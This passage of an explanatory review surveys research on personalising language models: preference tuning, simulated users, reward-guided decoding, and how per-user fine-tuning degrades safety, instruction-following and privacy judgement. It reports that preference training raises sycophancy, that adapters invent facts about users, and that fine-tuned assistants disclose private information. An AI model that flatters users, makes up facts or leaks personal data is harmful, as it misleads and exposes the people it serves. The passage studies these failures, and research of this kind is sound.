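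Tuning also changed the tone of the models' answers. GPT-5.4 scored them from 1 to 10 on several traits, and Kirk and colleagues estimated how each trait related to ratings among answers of the same length.

| Trait | Change in the tuned models | Rating points per point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.1 |

Relationship-seeking means acting as a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. Multiplying the two columns gives about 2.2 rating points for greater specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These are correlations, but they suggest that participants rewarded concrete advice more than flattery. The figures for the tuned models cover the pooled and personalised models together, so the rise in sycophancy comes with training on people's preferences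 in general. Personal vectors don't prevent this rise, and can increase it for a person who likes flattery.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the participants rated the acceptability of methods that learn from what people deliberately provide, such as ratings and stated wishes, at 74.2 on average. They rated methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits at 52.5. Learning from choices between answers is in the more acceptable group, which is a reason to use it even when the gain in quality is small.

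### Simulated participants give a different answer

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave it the person's demographics, their wishes for AI behaviour and a description of their values. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four models based on the real participant's conversations. In the other, it had its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

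| Measure | Real participants | GPT-4o reading real conversations | GPT-4o holding its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the favourite model | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Kendall's τ between rankings | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Model in first position ranked best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Model in last position ranked best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

The first two rows compare GPT-4o's rankings with those of the person it was playing. For real participants, these rows repeat the earlier comparison between each person's ranking and ratings. Random guessing would match the favourite 25% of the time.

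GPT-4o's results for the models' overall popularity had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the human results, but this is a fairly easy test with only four models, two of them clearly better than the others. When given the real conversations, GPT-4o ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, the reverse of the human order. The simulation therefore reflected the benefit of tuning but got the comparison that measures personalisation wrong.

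Simulating people's choices may also exaggerate the benefit of personalisation. In the original P-DPO study, with GPT-4o as the judge, the personalised model won or tied against pooled DPO in 62 to 66% of comparisons. When real participants chose in PRISM-X, the equivalent figure was about 53%. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

More basically, personal vectors are supposed to capture tastes that people reveal in their choices but never describe, and such a simulation cannot test this. GPT-4o received only descriptions, so it could not reward a model for learning anything else about the person.

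The simulated conversations were also unrealistic. GPT-4o tended to raise general policy questions such as universal basic income, while real people also talked about abortion, immigration and recent news. Its messages scored 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy, compared with 1.2 for real people, and 2.3 for naturalness, compared with 7.3. In response, the tested models were more sycophantic, specific and opinionated than they were with real people, so a simulation can misrepresent how a model behaves even if its final ranking is unbiased.

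Kirk and colleagues say they tested a common but simple kind of simulation, and that newer methods train the simulator on real behaviour. They recommend that people who keep using simulated users randomise the order of the options and match the simulator's style to real people's. Random order removes position bias from the averages, but each judgement is still noisy.

### Better ranking does not guarantee better text

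Accuracy on stored pairs is the usual way to choose between reward models. Rezk and colleagues tested whether it predicts how well a reward model can steer a language model. They used reward-guided decoding, which avoids training a separate language model for each person. At every step, the language model proposes several possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. The system picks the token v with the highest value of

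$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and λ sets the influence of the person's reward model.

First, they checked whether this combined score ranks stored pairs as well as the reward model does alone. It often didn't on Reddit TL;DR summaries, with apparently simulated users who differed in a simple two-way style preference. One method's accuracy fell from 77% with the reward model alone to between 50 and 55% with the combined score, whereas LoRe's went from 83% to 81%. Across methods, Kendall's τ between the two accuracies was only 0.08 to 0.31.

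On real PRISM choices, τ was 0.17 to 0.29. That test used only one pair from each of 139 newcomers, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, and that noise alone would weaken any correlation. On all the newcomers' test pairs, the pooled reward model was right 64.5% of the time, and no personalised model did better than 62.7%.

To examine the text itself, Rezk and colleagues created Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of researchers' papers. In each pair, the preferred title is the author's own and the rejected one comes from a paper with a similar abstract. The language model then writes a title, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words it shares with the real one. The table shows results with Qwen2.5 7B as the language model.

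| Method | Accuracy in ranking titles | ROUGE-1 of the written titles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, all parts trained together | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, parts trained in turn | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| The author's most relevant past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The first version of LoRe was almost 20 points less accurate than the pooled model at ranking titles, but the titles written with its help were just as good. The second version ranked titles as accurately as the pooled model but led to worse titles on average, with large differences between runs. Across all methods and sizes of language model, ranking accuracy was slightly negatively correlated with ROUGE-1.

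One reason may be that these reward models were trained to compare complete responses, while guided decoding uses them to score unfinished ones. Another is that steering can produce text unlike the stored pairs. In PRISM, for example, the researchers told the original models to keep their answers under 50 words. A reward model that wrongly gives very long answers high scores could still rank those short answers well, but if it is used to steer a language model, it will push the text towards very long answers.

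Using the same reward model to guide generation and to judge the results hides such errors. The pooled reward model scored titles generated with its guidance higher than unguided ones in 99.9% of cases, although ROUGE-1 had risen by only half a point.

In Pref-LaMP, putting past examples in the prompt gave the best titles with language models of 3 billion parameters or more. The prompted model did worst in PRISM-X, but its prompts only described the person, while the Pref-LaMP prompts included titles the author had written, which show directly what the output should look like. Someone who only chooses between answers provides no such examples. Pref-LaMP also scores titles by how closely they resemble the author's own, and nobody asked the authors whether they would have liked a different one better.

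## When per-user fine-tuning harms general behaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on one person's examples, unlike putting them in a prompt, changes the weights the model also uses to answer questions unrelated to that person's taste. Dong and colleagues call any resulting loss of general ability or safety the personalization tax.

If a developer fine-tunes a chat model on the woman's twenty pairs, training may overwrite general skills, such as arithmetic or following instructions about format, because they depend on some of the same weights. The model may also overfit. If most of the answers she chose happened to open with a question, it may start opening every answer that way. Even a model that learns her taste correctly may do harm. If she dislikes caveats, for example, it may leave out a warning about mixing two medicines.

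More choices from the user would reduce overfitting, and mixing general examples into the training data would help protect the model's other skills. Neither solves the problem when the user's preference conflicts with safety or accuracy, because a better fit makes the model follow that preference more reliably. Training on everyone's choices carries the same risk. In PRISM-X, sycophancy rose in both the pooled model and the personalised one.

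### How an adapter changes other answers

For an input vector x, a layer with weights W normally computes Wx. A LoRA adapter keeps W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. Because W stays frozen, a developer can restore the original model by removing the adapter. While the adapter is in place, though, it changes the layer's output for every input x where BAx isn't zero.

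If a rank-1 adapter, $BA = vk^\top$, is trained on cooking questions whose internal vectors all equal $k$, it shifts the output for a new input $x$ by $v(k^\top x)$. With input vectors of length 1, the output for a medical question whose vector has a cosine of 0.3 with $k$ moves 30% as far as the outputs for cooking questions, and in the same direction.

The training data doesn't show whether that shift is welcome. The loss is computed only on the woman's twenty pairs, so two adapters that score those pairs identically have the same loss, even if one of them ruins the model's arithmetic. DPO doesn't prevent this, because its loss compares the new model with the original only on the responses in her pairs.

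*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear classifier whose fine-tuning inputs are at right angles to all its earlier ones. The best adapter then uses only the directions of the new inputs, so BAx, the amount it adds to the scores for an input x, is zero for the old inputs. Their scores stay the same but shrink relative to the total size of the weights, and the paper measures forgetting by this relative score. Chat prompts are never this separate. Nearly all of them have the form of a user asking for something, so an adapter trained on a few requests can affect the response to any request.

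### The personalization tax in reward models

Dong and colleagues started from one reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning. They fine-tuned it with LoRA adapters, either separately for each user or on all users' preference pairs together, and tested it on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is agreed to be better. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Model | Change in accuracy on users' choices | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
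|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | – | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| P-SOUPS, simulated users | Separate | +15 points | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| P-SOUPS, simulated users | Pooled | −2 points | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| PersonalLLM, simulated users | Separate | +15 points | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| PersonalLLM, simulated users | Pooled | +11 points | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| Reddit TL;DR, five real labelers | Separate | 0 points | 93% | 84% | 97% |
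| Reddit TL;DR, five real labelers | Pooled | −2 points | 87% | 83% | 95% |

The study's headline figure is a decline of up to 20% in safety and reasoning. In the detailed scores, separate models for each user lost at most 10 points in safety and 7 in reasoning, both on P-SOUPS, where they also lost 20 points in ordinary chat. The pooled P-SOUPS model lost 22 points in safety and 26 in reasoning, even though it had no user-specific component and learned nothing useful about its users. Much of this "personalization tax" therefore comes from fine-tuning on contradictory choices, and training separate models avoided part of it. Opposite labels on the same pair of responses push the gap between their scores towards zero, even when one response is better, and this may have erased distinctions the starting model had learned.

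Some of the loss in the separate models may come from accurately learning a user's taste. A P-SOUPS user who wants concise answers should score a long answer low, even if RewardBench counts it as better. PersonalLLM shows that a large gain doesn't require a large loss, since separate models became 15 points more accurate on users' choices and lost only 4 points in safety and 1 in reasoning.

The results for real people are only partly reassuring. The separate TL;DR models kept their general scores but became no better at predicting the labelers' choices, so they may have learned very little.

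The experiment tested only reward models and didn't use them to steer a language model. The datasets also contain thousands of pairs per user, so the results are weak evidence about fine-tuning on twenty pairs.

### Adapters that learn a style and invent facts

*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compares two ways to give a language model a memory of one person. One trains a LoRA adapter on the person's history. The other retrieves the five most relevant passages from that history and adds them to the prompt.

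With Qwen3 4B, adapters were much better than retrieval at matching an author's style. For 50 real short-story authors, an adapter made each token of the author's unseen text about 1.6 times as likely on average, compared with 1.06 times for retrieval. This advantage disappeared with Llama 3.1 8B.

For facts, Deng used 50 synthetic users, whose conversation histories came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Half of the 600 questions were about facts in a user's history. The other half were about things the user had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy, and the right response was to say that the user hadn't mentioned them. The retrieval prompt included an instruction to do this if the passages were irrelevant, so Deng also tested the adapter with that instruction.

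| Memory | Correct on facts in the history | Correct on facts never mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Retrieval with instruction | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Adapter | 73.7% | 8.7% |
| Adapter with instruction | 70.7% | 53.3% |

Without the instruction, the adapter nearly always invented an answer when the history contained none. But the original model did almost as badly, so training didn't destroy an existing ability. The adapter learned many facts about each person but didn't learn to recognise when it lacked an answer. With the instruction, it still invented an answer almost half the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, when both methods had the instruction, the adapter's deficit against retrieval grew from 46 to 79 points.

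Retrieval has the opposite fault, since it missed nearly two thirds of the facts in the history. Averaged over both kinds of question, retrieval was right 67% of the time and the adapter with the instruction was right 62% of the time. Which is better depends on whether a missing fact or an invented one does more harm.

Deng also traced the invented facts to particular weights. Removing the adapter's changes to the query weights in layers 21 to 35, which help determine what the model attends to, raised accuracy on absent facts from 40% to 73% but lowered accuracy on present facts from 42% to 22%. Doing the same in layers 5 to 19 changed each figure by at most 3 points. The weights that help the model recall real facts therefore also contribute to false ones, so a developer can't remove these changes to reduce invention without also losing some recall.

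### Losing the ability to follow instructions

Deng's test with real product reviews went worse. For each of 50 people, Deng trained an adapter for 20 passes over about five reviews with star ratings, then used it to predict the person's rating of another product. The predictions were right 31.5% of the time, while always guessing the most common rating would have been right 59.5% of the time. In 20.5% of cases, the model didn't give a whole number from 1 to 5 as instructed. It often wrote a fraction such as "4/5", and sometimes continued with unrelated text. An adapter of this size has tens of millions of adjustable numbers, so five reviews determine almost nothing about its behaviour.

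Deng attributes the failure to lost instruction-following because accuracy rose to 100% when the model could output only the digits 1 to 5. That explanation is hard to accept, since the model had been right only 34.2% of the time even when its answers were read generously, so wrong formatting can't account for most of its errors. A perfect score is also implausible for real ratings, given how often people change their own ratings when asked again. It is believable that the model stopped following the required format, but the 100% accuracy probably reflects a fault in the test.

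A much larger study with real people separates overwriting from overfitting more clearly. *From Retrieval to Weights* (Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues, 2026) trained an adapter for each of 150 people on the web pages in their search histories, which they had visited but not written. The adapters used DoRA, a variant of LoRA, and made the small model Qwen3 0.6B better at predicting unseen pages from the same person's history, which rules out simple memorisation. But the adapted models did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions when the researchers read the answer from the letters A to D.

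The adapted models still had the knowledge to answer. When Wigbels and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answers' full texts on a set of control questions, the adapted models scored 70 to 72% and the original model 50%. Training on running text had taught them to continue a web page, and they could no longer use that knowledge to choose the letter of a multiple-choice answer. A developer would greatly overestimate the damage by testing them only with letters, and would miss it by testing only their knowledge.

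The adapters also did little to make the models resemble individual participants. About 28% of the improvement in predicting a person's unseen pages was specific to that person, and the rest carried over to other people's pages. On the knowledge test, the adapted models gave more probability to correct answers. When a participant had answered wrongly, the models became less likely to give that same wrong answer.

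### Weaker judgement about privacy

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's judgement about when to share what it knows about someone. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally effective responses. In one response the assistant used emails, files and other available information without asking, and in the other it asked for permission first. Neither response contained a privacy violation.

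The researchers fine-tuned six models either to act without asking or to ask first, then tested them on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 unrelated situations in which an assistant must decide whether to disclose something. Models trained to act without asking lost 70% of their original accuracy on average, and GPT-4o-mini lost 98%. Models trained to ask first lost less than 1.5%. Both groups had the same requests and the same amount of training, so fine-tuning by itself can't explain the loss. The first group had learned to act without asking, which suits an office assistant, and applied this behaviour to disclosure decisions, where it was inappropriate.

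Real conversations had a weaker effect in the same direction. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini lost 20 to 24% of their accuracy after training on 3,000 examples of emotional conversations, and 17 to 19% after training on customer support. Training on school mathematics caused no measurable loss. Ordinary tests showed little harm to the models trained on conversations. Their safety scores changed by at most 2%, and their general knowledge stayed stable or improved. Adding unused details about people's age or finances to the emotional conversations increased the privacy loss by 2 to 9 percentage points.

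Goel and colleagues pooled their training examples and didn't fit a model to any one person. The examples that did the most damage were first-person accounts of feelings, preferences and experiences, with an assistant that responded warmly over several turns. The results matter here because a private user's chat history may contain many such conversations, though usually far fewer than 3,000.

### Results with little or no harm

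*Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) treats a preference as a fact to insert into the model. For example, a user's love of cycling is represented as a link from "hobby" to "cycling". ROME, one of the methods the researchers tested, finds the layer that handles such a link and makes a rank-one change there. They also insert groups of synonyms for both ends of the link to help the edit work for differently worded questions.

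Two models were tested on general knowledge, mathematics and logical inference before and after editing. Across three editing methods and four tests, the largest average drop was 1.3 points. A small LoRA update did about as well as ROME, so the edits probably did little harm because they were small, not because of a special editing technique.

The preferences were synthetic, and the researchers didn't test safety. Two of the four tests could hardly have revealed damage, because both models scored over 99% on one before and after editing, and about 40% or less on the other, which asks for "True" or "False". The results are averages over five edits, so they don't show what happens when a developer writes dozens of preferences into the same model.

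Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level*, change how much each part of a text counts in training. Their method, PerCE, computes the probability of every token twice, with and without the person's past writing $p_u$ in the prompt. The token's weight is the difference

$$\log P(y_i \mid p_u, x, y_{<i}) - \log P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

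limited to between 0.8 and 5. Words that the model could predict only from the person's history therefore count up to about six times as much as words anyone might have written.

The researchers trained on 2,000 examples of real people's writing per task, pooled across users. On two general tests of reading and reasoning, PerCE scored 4 to 14 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't include the untuned models, so PerCE may have preserved their ability or just lost less of it than ordinary fine-tuning did. Ordinary fine-tuning was also much more sensitive to the learning rate on one of the tasks, so a lower rate might have reduced the difference.

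PerCE's advantage was larger in conversation. A language model rated how well Qwen3 4B's replies suited simulated users, on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen3 4B scored 1.07 after ordinary training on written posts and 2.76 with PerCE. A score as low as 1.07 suggests that ordinary training had badly damaged its ability to hold a conversation.

### When harm is likely

| Study | Training | Data | Test | Result |
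|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Separate reward models | P-SOUPS, 6 simulated users | Safety, reasoning | −10 and −7 points |
| Dong and colleagues | Separate reward models | TL;DR, 5 real labelers | Safety, reasoning | +1 and 0 points |
| Deng | Adapter per user | About 12 question–answer pairs and a life story per synthetic user | Facts never mentioned | 8.7% correct, 9.7% before |
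| Deng | Adapter per user | About 5 reviews from each of 50 real people | Predicting a star rating | 20.5% of answers in the wrong format |
| Wigbels and colleagues | Adapter per user | Web pages visited by each of 150 real people | Multiple choice | Chance when answering by letter, but more knowledge |
| Goel and colleagues | Pooled fine-tuning | 3,000 real conversations | Privacy, safety | Privacy −17 to −24%, safety within 2% |
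| Goel and colleagues | Pooled fine-tuning | 3,000 mathematics problems | Privacy | No measurable change |
| Huang and colleagues | Model editing | One synthetic preference per edit | Knowledge, reasoning | At most −1.3 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Token-weighted, pooled | 2,000 real texts per task | Reading, reasoning | 4 to 14 points above ordinary fine-tuning |

Harm seems to depend more on how much the model is trained relative to the amount of data than on the amount of data alone. Training a large adapter on five reviews for 20 passes did damage, while training on a single preference did almost none when the change to the model was small.

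The form of the training data also affects general behaviour. Models lost the ability to answer in a required format after training on web pages or a handful of reviews, and seem to have become poor at conversation after training on posts. Preference pairs between chatbot answers should be safer in this respect, because the responses already look like what the model has to write.

The behaviour a model learns from its training data can outweigh both. Goel and colleagues found a severe loss or almost none with the same requests, depending on whether the assistant in the data asked before using private information. The data contained no harmful examples, so a developer couldn't detect the problem by looking for them.

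None of these studies fine-tuned a chat model on one real person's preference pairs and then tested its safety, so the size of the safety loss in that case is unknown. Small differences in the table also deserve little weight, because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that safety scores after fine-tuning varied surprisingly even with seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up.

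### Keeping the model close to its starting point

One safeguard is to mix general data into the training. The model then minimises its loss on the person's data plus λ times its loss on general examples. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive a limit on how much this costs the new task:

$$\lambda \sum_{x} \hat{D}(x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

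The sum covers only prompts that occur in both datasets, $\hat{D}(x)$ is how common a prompt is in the general data, and the KL term measures how much the answers in the general data differ from those in the new data. General examples about arithmetic therefore add nothing to the sum if the woman's pairs are all about cooking. But if she wants medical answers without caveats and the general data include caveats on the same questions, the model can't match both datasets. The developer has to decide which should take priority and set λ accordingly.

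Their experiments with Llama 2 7B also show that the choice of general data matters. The model was first trained on instructions answered by GPT-4. Mixing in other instructions preserved its behaviour better when GPT-4 had answered them than when an older model had. This mixed-in "safety" data consisted of general instructions, so the experiment measured how well the model kept its ordinary behaviour, not whether it refused harmful requests.

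Goel and colleagues tested mixing on privacy. GPT-4o-mini's loss of accuracy fell from 98% to 65% when half the training examples showed an assistant that asked first. For the emotional conversations, removing the 10% of examples that pushed the model furthest from its privacy-preserving behaviour cut the loss from 24% to 15%. Neither measure came close to restoring the original model.

A developer without suitable general data can limit how far the weights move, which is shrinkage towards the original model instead of the average person. Chen and colleagues show that if the weights stay within a distance ε of their starting point, the general loss rises by at most Lε, where L bounds how steeply that loss changes nearby. In their experiments, this kept general behaviour closer to the original than mixing did, but the model learned less of the new task. Xu and colleagues find the same trade-off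 for a penalty on the size of a LoRA adapter. A strong enough penalty makes the best adapter zero, and as the penalty approaches zero, the adapter can grow without limit.

Deng tried both kinds of safeguard on the product reviews. One version mixed in general instructions, and another penalised changes to the model's output probabilities. Both reached nearly 100% accuracy, but so did a version that only used a smaller adapter. The doubts about that test also apply here, so the results give no basis for choosing between the versions.

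*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) shows that a model can satisfy a limit on average damage and still get worse on a substantial fraction of safety prompts. For example, if the average loss on safety prompts may rise by 0.1, the loss on one prompt in ten can rise by 1, which cuts the probability of the safe answer on those prompts to 37% of what it was. A developer would do better to limit the share of prompts on which the model gets much worse.

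The generic-user term in P-DPO's loss may not protect general behaviour, because it uses the same preference pairs as the personal term and so contains no information about arithmetic, privacy or any other skill absent from those pairs. Dong and colleagues used a reward-model version of this loss but didn't report RewardBench scores for it.

### Storing less of the person in the weights

A private adapter may have far more degrees of freedom than it needs to capture one person's preferences. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters trained separately for different people. On four tasks, 32 directions learned from some users' adapters accounted for 54 to 68% of the squared size of the changes in other users' adapters. Random directions would account for less than 1%.

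Their method, LINEUP, therefore learns a bank of shared adapters from many users. A newcomer's history determines which of them to use, and each question adjusts the mix. The only numbers trained for that person form a vector c of length eight, which shifts the model's internal state h at selected layers:

$$h' = h + aVc$$

All users share the matrix *V* at a given layer, and *a* selects the positions in the text to correct. The private adapters in the same tests had 4.19 million numbers each. LINEUP outperformed them on all six tasks, which used real people's data, and reduced the error in predicting product ratings by 11.4% compared with the best alternative.

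All six tasks measure personalisation, so they don't show how well LINEUP preserves general skills. Its design should reduce overfitting, because eight numbers per user can't store much. A developer can also test the shared parts thoroughly before any new user arrives, which would be impractical for a million private adapters. But if one of the shared directions makes answers more flattering, eight numbers are enough to increase flattery.

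Keeping personal data outside the weights avoids overwriting them. Goel and colleagues put up to 256 examples of the overeager office assistant in a prompt and found no significant loss of privacy judgement, although fine-tuning on such examples had severely damaged it. Retrieval also did far better than adapters at recognising when a person had never mentioned a fact.

Prompts also have weaknesses. In Huang and colleagues' tests, models given a preference at the start of a conversation took it into account less than 20% of the time by the eighth turn, while edited models continued to take it into account through all ten turns. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that retrieved text can also change how safely a model behaves. Developers therefore still have to test the model together with the personal data.

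A method that imitates fine-tuning may change a model's general behaviour even if it leaves the weights alone. The method in *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) estimates how training on a person's texts would change the model's next-token scores, then adds that change while the model writes. On real authors' paper titles, it scored 0.440 for word overlap with the true title, compared with 0.461 for actual fine-tuning. Its changes to the next-token scores had a cosine similarity of 0.875 with those from fine-tuning. A method that reproduces the benefits this closely may also reproduce the harms, though a developer can switch it off for medical questions and leave it on for cooking questions.
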